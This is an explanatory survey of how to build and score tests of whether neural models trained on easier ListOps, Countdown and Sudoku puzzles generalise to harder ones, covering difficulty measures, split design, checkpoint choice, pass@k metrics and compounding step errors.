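# Testing whether models generalise beyond their training difficulty on ListOps, Countdown and Sudoku

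## The three puzzles and what it means to generalise beyond training

ListOps, Countdown and Sudoku are puzzles that researchers use to study reasoning in neural networks. In ListOps, the solver evaluates a nested expression. In Countdown, the solver uses arithmetic to reach a target from a handful of numbers. In Sudoku, the solver completes a partly filled grid without repeating a digit in any row, column or box. A short program can generate puzzles of each kind at whatever difficulty the researcher chooses, and another can check the answers. Researchers can therefore train a model on easier puzzles and then test it on harder ones.

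The experiment tests what the model has learned. A network that solves new puzzles of the size it trained on may have acquired a procedure, such as "work out the innermost bracket, then move outwards", which works just as well on a bigger puzzle. Or it may have picked up regularities that hold for small puzzles but not for others. Tests on small puzzles can't distinguish the two, because both produce right answers there. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, described the contrast as one between a scalable method and a memorised mapping from inputs to outputs. They compared the scalable method to the way a person who has learned to solve small mazes can solve a much larger one with the same technique by spending more time on it.

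### Rules and worked examples

Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, introduced the first puzzle to find out whether networks could learn to parse, that is, to work out which parts of a sequence belong together. An expression applies operations to lists of single digits, and any item in a list may itself be another operation. The operations are MAX (the largest item), MIN (the smallest), MED (the median) and SUMMOD (the last digit of the sum). The answer is always a single digit. Here is an example from Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*:

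SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8))

The inner MIN(2, 5) is 2, so the MAX is the larger of 2 and 7, which is 7. The other branch, MIN(3, 8), is 3. The sum of 7 and 3 is 10, and SUMMOD keeps the last digit, so the answer is 0. The expression has a nesting depth of 3 because its longest chain of nested operations runs from SUMMOD through MAX to MIN.

Deeper expressions take more memory to evaluate. Someone reading the expression from left to right meets SUMMOD and MAX before any of the values they apply to, and has to remember both operations until their brackets close. Within one list, there is little else to remember (for MAX, only the largest number so far). But the number of unfinished operations grows with depth, and Nangia and Bowman argued that a network with a fixed amount of memory must eventually run out.

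Countdown takes its name from a television programme that, according to Alliot (2015), in *(The Final) Countdown*, has run on Britain's Channel 4 since 1982. Contestants receive six numbers from a set of 24 (1 to 10 twice over, plus 25, 50, 75 and 100) and combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Researchers vary how many numbers there are and how large the target may be. In an example from Kim and No, the numbers are 86, 28, 13 and 31 and the target is 96:

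86 + 28 = 114, then 31 − 13 = 18, then 114 − 18 = 96

Each step replaces two numbers in the pool with their result. Another solution is 86 + 28 + 13 − 31 = 96. The rules differ slightly between papers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) requires every number to be used exactly once, while Kim and No also accept solutions that leave some numbers unused.

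Countdown is hard because there are so many combinations to try. With four numbers, there are 6 possible pairs for the first step, 3 for the second and 1 for the last, with four operations available each time. That makes 18 × 64 = 1,152 paths, the figure given in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) for its version of the game. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a looser count that treats different orderings of the same calculation as distinct. Six numbers can be ordered in 720 ways and bracketed in 42, with 4⁵ choices of operation, which gives 720 × 42 × 4⁵ = 30,965,760 possibilities. That is about four thousand times the 7,680 that the same formula gives for four numbers. In general, deciding whether a target is reachable is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows a method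 for finding one that stays fast as the list of numbers grows.

Sudoku normally has a 9×9 grid, in which each row, each column and each 3×3 box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. A 4×4 version uses the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes:

```
? . | 3 .
. 4 | . .
----+----
2 . | . .
. . | . 1
```

The cell marked "?" must hold 1, because its row already has a 3, its column has a 2 and its box has a 4. No single one of these three rules would have been enough. The cell to its right could have held 1 or 2, so it must now hold 2. A solver can finish this small grid with deductions like these. On hard 9×9 puzzles (those that Qin and colleagues use have only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in), a solver may run out of deductions it can make. It then has to guess a digit, follow the consequences, and undo the guess if they lead to a contradiction.

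The three puzzles require different kinds of work. In ListOps, the solver receives the whole calculation and only has to carry it out in the order set by the brackets. In Countdown, it has to find the calculation, and it can do every step of arithmetic correctly and still miss the target. In Sudoku, the layout of the answer is known from the start and there is no arithmetic, but the cells depend on one another, so a wrong digit may look fine until much later. There is no strong reason to expect a model that copes with one of these puzzles to cope with the others.

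### Why researchers generate puzzles, and what puzzles leave out

The usual reasoning benchmarks are fixed sets of questions. A question that has been on the internet for a while may well be in a model's training data, in which case the model can answer it from memory. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* partly for this reason, and partly because a puzzle requires no knowledge beyond its rules. A generator can also produce as many new puzzles as needed.

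Control over difficulty is the larger advantage. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, present a library of more than 100 puzzle generators, and they separate the settings that make a puzzle harder from those that only change how it looks, such as variable names or number formats. A researcher who turns up the first kind while leaving the second alone knows what has changed between training and test. (With exam questions, one can rarely say exactly why one is harder than another.)

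Many datasets check a model's answer against a single reference answer. This would be unfair in Countdown, where a model may find a valid solution that differs from the reference. *ReSyn* (2026) describes an alternative in which each question comes with a verifier, a small program that accepts any valid answer. Such a program is easy to write for Countdown and Sudoku, even when the puzzle is very hard to solve. In ListOps, the checker has to solve the problem itself by evaluating the expression, but this takes a computer almost no time.

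In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language-model benchmarks and breaks it into parts. Two of them are difficult for puzzles to satisfy: content validity (whether the test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure) and ecological validity (whether it is relevant to real settings). The three puzzles are well suited to testing whether a learned procedure extends to larger cases, but they cover rather little of "reasoning" as a whole. Shojaee and colleagues concede that their own puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks and don't require the knowledge that real problems do, and that in less structured fields it may not be possible to check an argument step by step. Puzzles also come with the problem already defined, while in ordinary work defining the problem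 is often a large part of the work.

Even then, a right answer on a hard puzzle does not prove that the model used the intended procedure. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) make this point about chains of repeated operations in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, and it also applies to ListOps. The value of MAX(9, …) is 9 whatever the other arguments are, because no digit is larger. An expression can therefore be fifty levels deep and still be solvable from its first two symbols.

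### Kinds of generalisation

Structural difficulty is a countable property of a puzzle that makes it harder: nesting depth in ListOps, the number of inputs in Countdown, and the number of blank cells or necessary guesses in Sudoku. A test puzzle is in-distribution if it comes from the same generator and the same range of settings as the training puzzles. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from outside that range or from another generator. The term "OOD" is not very informative unless one specifies how the puzzle differs from those in training. A Countdown puzzle might have more numbers than any in training, a target from a range that training left out, or a solution of an unfamiliar shape, and each tests a different kind of generalisation.

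*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which reasoning counts as in-distribution when both the answer and the path to it lie near some training example. That may be closer to what people care about, but it requires a definition of "near". When a generator produces the puzzles, researchers can read the boundary of the training distribution from its settings.

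Three kinds of OOD generalisation come up again and again:

- **Length generalisation** is solving instances larger than any seen in training, such as Countdown with five numbers after training on three and four.
- **Depth generalisation** is solving expressions with more levels of nesting than any seen in training. It differs from length: a MAX over fifty digits is long but has depth 1, while the SUMMOD expression worked through above packs three levels into four operations and five digits.
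- **Compositional generalisation** is solving instances of familiar size that need a combination of known steps absent from training. A model might have seen MIN inside MAX and MED inside SUMMOD, but never MIN directly inside SUMMOD.

The first and third have older names in the study of language. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) uses "productivity" for the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training, and "systematicity" for the ability to recombine known parts. It takes the second term from a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. The standard example of systematicity is that someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Park and colleagues criticise evaluations of language models for often conflating the two abilities, which are easy to confuse because a longer puzzle usually allows new combinations as well.

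Length and nesting don't describe Sudoku difficulty well, because every 9×9 puzzle has 81 cells and nothing is nested. *DART* (2026), which uses the common phrase "easy-to-hard generalisation", mentions two ways to make a problem harder: increase its size, or give less information. Removing filled-in cells from a Sudoku is an example of the second.

*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general notion that covers such cases, called complexity out-of-distribution generalisation. A model generalises in this sense if it maintains its performance on test instances whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training instance. Complexity depends on the solution rather than the length of the input, so a short logic puzzle can be more complex than a long row of identical letters.

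The paper defines "complex" using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For a puzzle x with solution y, K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x. A test puzzle is out-of-distribution in the computational sense if its K(y | x) is larger than that of every training puzzle. The representational sense is defined the same way using K(x), the length of the shortest description of the puzzle itself.

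The formula is a poor fit for these three puzzles, though. One short program evaluates every ListOps expression, however deep. Another solves every Sudoku by trial and error, and a third does the same for Countdown. K(y | x) can therefore never exceed the length of the relevant program (plus a small constant), and it hardly distinguishes an easy puzzle from a hard one. The number of steps the program has to run does grow with difficulty. Samiei and colleagues note that Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, and in practice they use stand-ins such as the number of reasoning steps. For these puzzles the stand-in is the better definition. It also fits the original question, because one hopes the model has found a single short program that works at every depth.

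They also argue that more training data alone can't solve the problem, because a test puzzle can always be harder than anything in the training set. That is true of ListOps and Countdown, which have no upper limit on difficulty. It isn't strictly true of 9×9 Sudoku, which has an enormous but finite number of puzzles, so some puzzle must be the hardest. Even when harder puzzles always exist, a model trained only on easy ones might still learn the general procedure, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

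### The kinds of model

Most of the experiments involve transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens (digits, symbols or pieces of words) through a stack of layers, in which each position can draw on information from others. An autoregressive transformer writes its output one token at a time, from left to right. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, but it can write out intermediate steps, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, before its answer.

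A looped model applies the same layers repeatedly. Liang and colleagues explain that this adds computation without adding parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and that some designs let the user run more passes on a hard puzzle than the model made in training. These extra passes are one form of test-time compute, which means extra steps or attempts without retraining. Recurrent reasoning models, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), are small looped networks that refine a whole answer grid in this way.

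Masked diffusion models can fill in an answer in any order, rather than left to right. During training, a random share of the answer's tokens is hidden, and the model learns to restore them from the rest. To solve a puzzle, it starts with the entire answer hidden and usually fills in its most confident predictions first. This seems natural for Sudoku, since people also do the easy cells first.

Finally, researchers train some general-purpose language models further by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a puzzle, a verifier scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In Park and colleagues' Countdown experiments, an attempt earns 0.1 for putting its final expression in the right format and another 0.9 if the expression is correct. This stage of training includes no worked solutions, though the text used in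 earlier training may have contained many.

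## Building a test whose hard cases lie outside the training range

Training below some level of structural difficulty and testing above it can go wrong in two ways. Raising one difficulty setting may also change other properties of the puzzles, so a failure could have several causes. Or the test puzzles may score higher on the chosen difficulty measure without requiring anything that the training puzzles didn't.

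### ListOps: depth, length and number of arguments

Nangia and Bowman generated 90,000 training expressions and 10,000 test expressions with the same script, so their original test set is in-distribution. That was fine for a study of parsing, but reusing the script to make harder expressions is a problem. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that the script doesn't strictly control depth. Each argument of a list has a fixed probability of becoming another list, so the depth varies at random.

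Suppose a list has *a* arguments on average, and each becomes a list with probability *p*. Ignoring any cap on depth, the expected number of lists at level *d* is (*pa*)^(*d*−1). With *p* = 0.3 and three arguments, the fifth level has 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 lists on average. With five arguments, it has 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. Wider lists therefore also make the expression deeper and much longer. If a model then fails, the score doesn't show whether the cause was width, depth or length.

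The dataset's mean depth of 9.6 can also mislead, because it is not comparable with a depth of 7 or 8 in a dataset that counts nested operations. Nangia and Bowman measured depth on binary parse trees, in which a list grows by one item at a time, and averaged it over all the symbols in an expression. On this scale MAX(2, 9, 4, 0) has a depth of about 3.3, although it contains only one operation. The MAX and the 2 are five branches below the top, and the 9, the 4, the 0 and the closing bracket are at depths 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the mean is 20/6.

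Chowdhury and Caragea (2023), in *Beam Tree Recursive Cells*, went some way towards separating length from the number of arguments. They trained on expressions with at most 100 tokens, 20 levels and 5 arguments per list, and tested on several sets:

| Test set | Tokens | Arguments per list | Outside the training range in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 200–300, 500–600 and 900–1,000 | up to 5 | length |
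| Arguments | 100–1,000 | 10 or 15 | arguments and length |
| Long Range Arena | 2,000 | 10 | arguments and length |

Nearly all expressions in the argument sets are also longer than anything in training, so these sets test length as well as width. The length sets control for this. Chowdhury and Caragea's best model performed well on them, so its drop on the argument sets must come mostly from the wider lists.

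Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs, has its own ListOps training set, which also allows ten arguments. Chowdhury and Caragea note that the same test expressions are in-distribution for a model trained on that set, so whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the training set.

In principle, a test builder can make expressions longer without making them deeper. Five levels of full five-argument lists can hold more than 4,600 tokens, so a 1,000-token expression can stay well below 20 levels. But the builder has to do this deliberately, by adding arguments to existing lists instead of nesting new ones.

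### ListOps: deep branches that don't affect the answer

Controlling nesting depth exactly is not enough either, because of shortcuts such as MAX(9, …), which a solver can answer without reading the rest. If four of a MAX's arguments are randomly chosen digits, there is about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one is a 9, and a MIN has the same chance of containing a 0. A model that ignored everything below a certain depth would therefore still get many deep expressions right.

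Csordás and colleagues deal with this by measuring what they call dependency depth. They draw the expression as a tree and keep only the branches that supplied a result. MAX and MIN each keep one branch, MED keeps one or two, and SUMMOD keeps them all. The depth of what remains is the dependency depth. Take this expression:

SUMMOD(MAX(9, MIN(7, MAX(4, 1))), 3)

The expression has a nesting depth of 4. The outer MAX selects the 9, so the MIN branch doesn't affect the result and can be removed. This leaves SUMMOD(MAX(9), 3), which has a dependency depth of 2, so a dataset sorted by dependency depth would not class the expression as deep.

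Csordás and colleagues then built splits with no depth in common, using depths up to 5 for training, 6 for validation, and 7 and 8 for the test (their appendix lists only 7). The training set has a million expressions and the other two have a thousand each. Each split has the same number of examples at every depth it covers, because random generation would otherwise produce mostly shallow ones. All three splits limit expressions to 50 tokens and lists to five arguments, so the test expressions exceed the training range only in depth.

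Because of the shared token limit, the shape of the expressions changes along with their depth. Eight nested lists with five arguments each already take 49 tokens, which leaves no room for side branches. The deepest test expressions must therefore have either fewer arguments per list or fewer side branches than a shallow expression could have. The limit is probably still worth keeping.

Dependency depth can also understate the work involved. If X is 2 in MAX(3, X), the procedure discards X, but a solver still has to evaluate X to learn that it is smaller than 3. This matters less in a test set, where the expression is just harder than its label, than in a training set. A training expression with a dependency depth of 5 could contain a discarded branch with eight levels, which would expose the model to deep nesting during training. Capping the ordinary nesting depth of the training expressions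 as well prevents this.

### Countdown: new targets or more numbers

Ye and colleagues generated Countdown puzzles with targets from 10 to 100 and held out a random 10% of the targets, about nine of the 91, for what they call an out-of-distribution evaluation. If 47 is held out, the training set probably still includes 46 and 48, with the same sorts of numbers to work from. Holding out targets rules out one kind of memorisation, where the model learns a stock of expressions for each target. But the test puzzles are no larger than the training puzzles, and there is no reason to think they are harder.

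The same experiments produce scores for puzzles with three, four and five numbers, labelled CD-3, CD-4 and CD-5. Ye and colleagues had 500,000 training puzzles of each size, so the steep fall in accuracy from CD-3 to CD-5 is not a failure to extrapolate. The CD-5 score measures how well a model solves five-number puzzles after training on many of them. *Breaking Diffusion* (Yu, Byun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same splits, so the same is true of its CD-5 scores. A test of length generalisation would have to stop training at four numbers and then test on five.

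In a less obvious case, *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language models on Countdown-34, a public dataset of three- and four-number puzzles by Jiayi Pan and colleagues. They evaluate the models on both that mixture and Countdown-4, which they describe as more challenging. Countdown-4 is harder on average because it leaves out the three-number puzzles, which made up almost half of Pan's dataset according to Park and colleagues, who examined it. But the models also trained on four-number puzzles, so the Countdown-4 result can't count as evidence of length generalisation. This isn't a flaw in the study, which is about how to choose training puzzles efficiently.

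Park and colleagues run a real length test, training on puzzles with three and four numbers and testing on puzzles with five and six. They also raise the limit on the model's output from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 for five numbers and 4,096 for six. If the limit were the same for every size, the model might fail some of the larger puzzles only because it ran out of tokens.

Whether more numbers make a Countdown puzzle harder depends on the rules. If a solution may leave some numbers unused, as Kim and No allow, a solvable four-number puzzle can still be solved the same way after a fifth number is added. Requiring solutions to use every number, as Park and colleagues do, avoids this. Under the looser rules, a test builder can search exhaustively for solutions that use fewer numbers and discard any puzzle that has one.

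To test compositional generalisation, the builder keeps the number of inputs fixed and holds out a form of solution instead. Removing only that form may not be enough, because the model could still learn it as part of a larger one. Park and colleagues wanted a model with no training on solutions of the form A/B + C, so they also removed every four-number form that extends it, such as A/B + C + D.

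### Countdown: what random generation leaves out

Even when the sizes are right, the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles produces a lopsided set. The generator picks a random tree of operations, fills it with random numbers, and keeps the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. To see what kinds of puzzle this produces, Park and colleagues reduce each solution to a pattern by replacing the numbers with letters. They treat two expressions as the same pattern if they differ only in ways that don't change the calculation, such as the order of the terms in a sum. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four.

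Some patterns can arise in many more ways than others. Four numbers have the same sum in any order and with any bracketing, so A + B + C + D can arise in 4! × 5 = 120 ways. A/(B − C/D) can arise in only one, because swapping two of the numbers or moving a bracket changes the calculation. Random trees with random numbers will therefore produce the plain sum far more often.

The range filter then skews the set further. Park and colleagues estimate that adding or subtracting two random numbers gives a result in range about half the time, while multiplying or dividing does so about 5% of the time. A direct count for numbers from 1 to 99 gives similar rates. Of the 9,801 ordered pairs, 4,851 have a sum of at most 99, 4,851 have a positive difference, 473 have a product of at most 99, and 473 divide exactly. The filter thus favours addition and subtraction over multiplication and division by about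 ten to one, and addition has a further advantage because a sum can be written in many ways.

Park and colleagues found that 18 of the 114 patterns solved none of 10,000 puzzles sampled from Pan's training data. Thirty-six patterns were missing from the 1,000 test puzzles. The average score on such a test mostly measures adding and subtracting. It could also hide a failure to learn. A model that Park and colleagues trained on this data improved smoothly in overall accuracy but never became reliable on most of the four-number patterns.

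Two other public generators, one of them in the library by Stojanovski and colleagues, reject any puzzle with a fraction along the way. This excludes

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

in which the bracket comes to 1/3. Park and colleagues call the restriction a mistake. One could also call it a choice of rules, since the television game doesn't allow fractions either. Whichever it is, the restriction removes some of the hardest four-number puzzles, and scores from generators with and without it are not directly comparable.

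Their correction is to reverse the order of generation:

1. Choose a pattern.
2. Fill it with numbers drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 99.
3. Keep the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99.
4. Repeat until the pattern has 4,000 distinct puzzles, or until 10 million attempts have gone by.

They set aside ten puzzles per pattern, which gives 1,140 for testing and leaves 418,619 for training. They also choose test puzzles by pattern at the larger sizes, with ten for each of the 558 five-number patterns and one for each of the 3,494 six-number patterns.

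The result is close to balanced, but fifteen patterns never reached 4,000, and A × B × C × D ended up with 188 because four random numbers rarely have a product below 100. A puzzle generated from one pattern may also have a solution that follows another, so finding out which patterns a model can use requires looking at the expressions it writes, as Park and colleagues do. A balanced average gives a rare pattern as much weight as a common one. This is sensible for measuring the range of solutions a model has learned, but it doesn't predict the model's score on puzzles from an ordinary generator.

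### Sudoku: four measures of difficulty

ListOps and Countdown each have an obvious parameter to increase to make problems harder. Sudoku has at least four possible measures of difficulty, and which of two puzzles is harder can depend on the measure used.

The simplest measure of Sudoku difficulty is the number of clues, or equivalently of blank cells. A generator can set it directly, and puzzles with fewer clues tend to be harder because there is less to deduce from. But the number of clues tracks difficulty only loosely. If a puzzle requires a guess, filling in a few cells that a solver would have deduced before that point adds clues but leaves the hard step unchanged. The 4×4 grid in the previous section has 12 of its 16 cells blank, about the same proportion as a 9×9 grid with 61 blanks, yet it requires no guessing.

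Another approach is to count the guesses made by a solver that guesses and backtracks. This comes closer to measuring the work needed to solve the puzzle, but the count depends on the solver. In the same 4×4 grid, the top right cell could hold a 2 or a 4 if we look only at its own row, column and box. But the other two blank cells in the top row belong to a box that already has a 4, so the row's 4 has to go in the corner. A solver that fills a cell only when a single digit fits there can't make this deduction, and on a larger grid it may have to guess where a better solver would not. The count also depends on luck, because the first digit the solver tries may happen to be right. A guess count therefore means little without the solver's rules, and it helps to average over several random orders of guessing.

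Human solvers usually grade a puzzle by the most advanced technique it requires. The ranking of techniques is partly conventional, and a puzzle that needs an advanced step once gets the same grade as one that needs it ten times. If the test puzzles require a technique that no training puzzle required, the model also has to discover a new rule. If they instead require more guesses, it may only have to repeat a familiar routine of trial and error more often. The question in this field is whether a model can extend a procedure, which is a different ability from discovering a rule.

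The last candidate is grid size, which seems comparable to expression length in ListOps. A 16×16 grid has 256 cells instead of 81, but it also has sixteen symbols, and a model trained on 9×9 grids could fail just because it has never learned what the extra seven mean. A larger grid isn't necessarily harder either, since one with only a few blanks is easy.

The number of guesses a published Sudoku solver makes is probably the best of the four difficulty measures for testing whether a procedure extends to harder cases, with the grid size held fixed and the number of clues also reported.

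### Sudoku-OOD and Sudoku-Extreme

The names of two datasets suggest that they contain tests of this kind. Sudoku-OOD uses the number of blanks. Its training puzzles have 39 to 50 blank cells and its test puzzles have 47 to 64. In terms of clues, that is 31 to 42 for training and 17 to 34 for testing. (Seventeen is the minimum for a 9×9 puzzle with only one solution.)

The training and test ranges overlap, so a test puzzle with 48 blanks is in-distribution by the dataset's own measure. A single average over the test set combines such puzzles with sparser ones. Reporting accuracy separately for each number of blanks solves this, and only puzzles with 51 or more blanks count as outside the training range. Some of these will still be solvable by simple deductions, because a low clue count doesn't guarantee a hard puzzle. Running a solver over the test set would show how many puzzles require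 more guesses than the training puzzles did.

Sudoku-Extreme consists of very hard puzzles, but its training and test puzzles are equally hard. The usual experiment trains the model on only 1,000 puzzles, so it tests the difficult problem of learning from very little data, but not generalisation to harder puzzles.

Yu and colleagues train on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles instead. They argue that with 1,000 examples the result may depend largely on a network's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its design. Their results table lists models trained on the full set next to HRM and TRM figures from the 1,000-puzzle setting, and marks the difference. The two groups of scores are not directly comparable. A high score in either setting does not show that a model can generalise beyond the difficulty it trained on.

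The Sudoku experiment by Ye and colleagues doesn't involve a shift either. They trained on the first 100,000 puzzles in a collection of a million and tested on the next 1,000. A model can solve every puzzle in that test, as theirs did, and still fail on harder ones.

Sudoku also makes it unusually easy to miss copies of training puzzles in the test set. Exchanging all the 3s and 7s in a puzzle gives a grid that looks different but has the same logic, and there are 9! = 362,880 ways to relabel the digits. Swapping two rows within the same band of three, or reflecting the grid, also preserves the logic. A program can catch these copies by converting every puzzle to a standard form before comparing them. Countdown needs a simpler version of this check, since 3, 4, 7 and 7, 3, 4 are the same set of numbers.

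### Choosing the checkpoint

Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and then choose one to report. If they choose the one with the highest score on the hard test set, that score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on unseen difficulty, because they used the test to select the model.

The choice of checkpoint can change how models rank. Park and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They report the final checkpoint for the two smaller models, but for the largest they report the checkpoint just before its training reward began to decline. That checkpoint solved 75% of five-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts, while the final one solved 61%. The smaller models solved 68%, so the largest model ranks first or last depending on the checkpoint. The selection was legitimate, because the training reward came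 only from three- and four-number puzzles, and Park and colleagues publish both figures. Still, the comparison would be cleaner with the same selection rule for all three models.

Another option is to choose a checkpoint on a validation set between training and test, such as the depth-6 set in Csordás and colleagues' ListOps split. This leaves depths 7 and 8 unused until the test, but it does use some information from beyond the training range, since it favours models that already handle one extra level. Choosing only with fresh puzzles from the training range is stricter. For a different task, in which a model applies a chain of lookup tables, Csordás and colleagues built both kinds of validation set, one with the training lengths of up to 5 and one with lengths 6 to 8, and kept lengths 9 and 10 for the test.

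### A checklist for the builder

- State the measure of difficulty and its exact range in training and in the test. If the ranges overlap, report the overlapping puzzles separately.
- Compare the two sets on everything else that is countable, such as length, number of arguments, mix of operations and symbols used. Hold these fixed, or add a control set that changes only one of them.
- Confirm that the hard part is necessary. In ListOps this means checking the dependency depth, in Countdown looking for solutions that use fewer numbers, and in Sudoku running a solver with simple deductions only.
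- Search the training set for hard cases that slipped in, and both sets for duplicates, including reordered and relabelled ones.
- Keep a test set of new puzzles from the training range. Without it, a model that can't extend its procedure looks the same as one that never learned the task.
- Choose the checkpoint and all other settings with validation puzzles from the training range. If an intermediate difficulty is used instead, say so, and exclude it from the claimed generalisation. The hard test set should play no part in the choice.

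## Scoring the answers and ruling out accumulated errors

Even with a clean split between easy and hard puzzles, the conclusion can depend on the choice of score. A model that solves every Countdown puzzle in four of 32 attempts gets full marks on one common score and zero on another. Harder puzzles also tend to need more steps, so a model that has learned the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake would do worse on them.

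### Exact match, cell accuracy and valid solutions

Exact match is the share of puzzles for which the whole output is correct. A Sudoku grid with two wrong digits scores zero, the same as a grid of random digits. The score also depends on what the model has to write. In ListOps the output is usually just the final digit, so guessing succeeds about one time in ten, and mistakes in branches that don't affect the answer go unnoticed. Kim and No instead require the model to write the value of every operation, and count an answer as correct only if all the values are right. For their example SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)), the model has to write 2, 7, 3, 0, which random guessing would produce once in 10,000 tries. Scores from the two formats are not comparable.

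*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gives a correction for guessing, (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *a* is the accuracy and *b* is the accuracy expected by chance. With *b* = 0.1, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.

Cell accuracy gives partial credit in Sudoku, so it can show progress on puzzles that the model can't yet finish. It should cover only the cells that were blank at the start, because a model that just copied 25 clues would get 31% of all 81 cells right. Cell accuracy doesn't determine how many grids the model solves, because ten wrong cells could all be in one grid or spread across ten.

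Countdown problems can have several right answers, so Kim and No's checker works through an answer one equation at a time. It confirms that both operands are still in the pool of available numbers and that the arithmetic is right. The last result must equal the target. For example, if the numbers are 86, 28, 13 and 31 and the target is 96, the answer "86 + 28 = 114, 114 − 18 = 96" fails because 18 was never in the pool, even though the arithmetic is correct and ends at the target. Kim and No found that matching against the recorded solutions instead gave their models similar overall scores. Validity checking is still all or nothing, so an answer that reaches 95 scores the same as gibberish.

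### Several attempts at each puzzle

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same puzzle. Park and colleagues sample 32 answers per puzzle and report three scores. Pass@32 is the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer, all-correct@32 is the share with 32 correct answers, and average accuracy is the share of all the answers that are correct. Here are three invented models, each tested on ten puzzles:

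| Model | Correct answers out of 32 | pass@32 | all-correct@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 on every puzzle | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| B | 32 on six puzzles, 0 on four | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 31 on every puzzle | 100% | 0% | 96.9% |

Models A and C both score perfectly on pass@32 and very poorly on all-correct@32, even though C is almost always right. Only average accuracy separates them. But average accuracy doesn't distinguish B, which scores 60%, from a model that solves every puzzle about 60% of the time.

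Pass@32 is practical for Countdown, because a program can check 32 attempts and keep a valid one. It would be nearly useless for ListOps, where the answer is a single digit and 32 random guesses include the right one with probability 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%.

A model with very little skill can still have a respectable pass@32. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* on every puzzle, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Park and colleagues' smallest model had an average accuracy of 2% on three-number puzzles and a pass@32 of 42% before they trained it on Countdown. The formula gives 48%, and they take the similarity as a sign that the untrained models were guessing. The fit is looser for their largest model (97% predicted, 88% observed), as expected if some puzzles are easier to guess than others.

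Together, the three scores show how success is spread across the puzzles. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, the smallest model was tested on five-number puzzles and scored 68% on pass@32, 13% on all-correct@32 and 36% on average accuracy. So it never solved 32% of the puzzles, always solved 13%, and solved the other 55% in only some of its attempts. About 42% of its answers to that last group were right ((0.36 − 0.13)/0.55). The model has learned something that extends to five numbers, but it applies it unreliably.

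### When small errors add up

Suppose a puzzle takes *k* steps, and the model gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that two steps are both right is *q* × *q*, and the chance that the whole answer is right is

*A* = *q*^*k*

A model that gets each step right with probability *q* = 0.99 solves 90% of ten-step puzzles but only 37% of hundred-step puzzles. It is equally reliable at each step in both cases, but on a graph the drop looks like a failure to generalise.

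To compare two levels of difficulty, one doesn't need to know *q*. If the easier puzzles take *k*₁ steps and the harder ones *k*₂, then

*A*₂ = *A*₁^(*k*₂/*k*₁)

Kim and No's masked diffusion model, trained on ListOps expressions of depths 1 to 5, scored 0.996 at depth 5 and 0.330 at depth 6. If depth-6 expressions had twice as many operations as depth-5 ones, the baseline would predict a depth-6 score of 0.996² ≈ 0.992.

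Doubling is only an assumption, but small errors adding up wouldn't explain the drop even with the largest possible increase in operations. The answer format has room for 20 values, and a depth-5 expression contains at least five operations, so the number of operations can grow at most fourfold. That would give a prediction of 0.996⁴ ≈ 0.984. A prediction of 0.330 would require about 277 times as many operations at depth 6 as at depth 5.

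The independence assumption is false in places, because a wrong inner value usually makes the values outside it wrong too. This doesn't matter when the score requires every step to be right, because the answer has already failed at the first mistake. However the steps depend on each other, the probability of a fully correct answer is the probability that the first step is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. The baseline only needs to assume that these conditional probabilities don't fall on harder puzzles.

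It also treats all puzzles of one size as equally hard, which can make it badly wrong. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 9×9 Sudoku, HRM filled 86.1% of blank cells correctly and solved 63.5% of grids. If errors were independent, HRM would solve only 0.861⁵⁵, or about 0.03%, of grids with 55 blanks. The errors must be heavily concentrated in the grids that HRM failed, where roughly 38% of the blank cells were wrong (13.9/36.5, if failed and solved grids have similar numbers of blanks).

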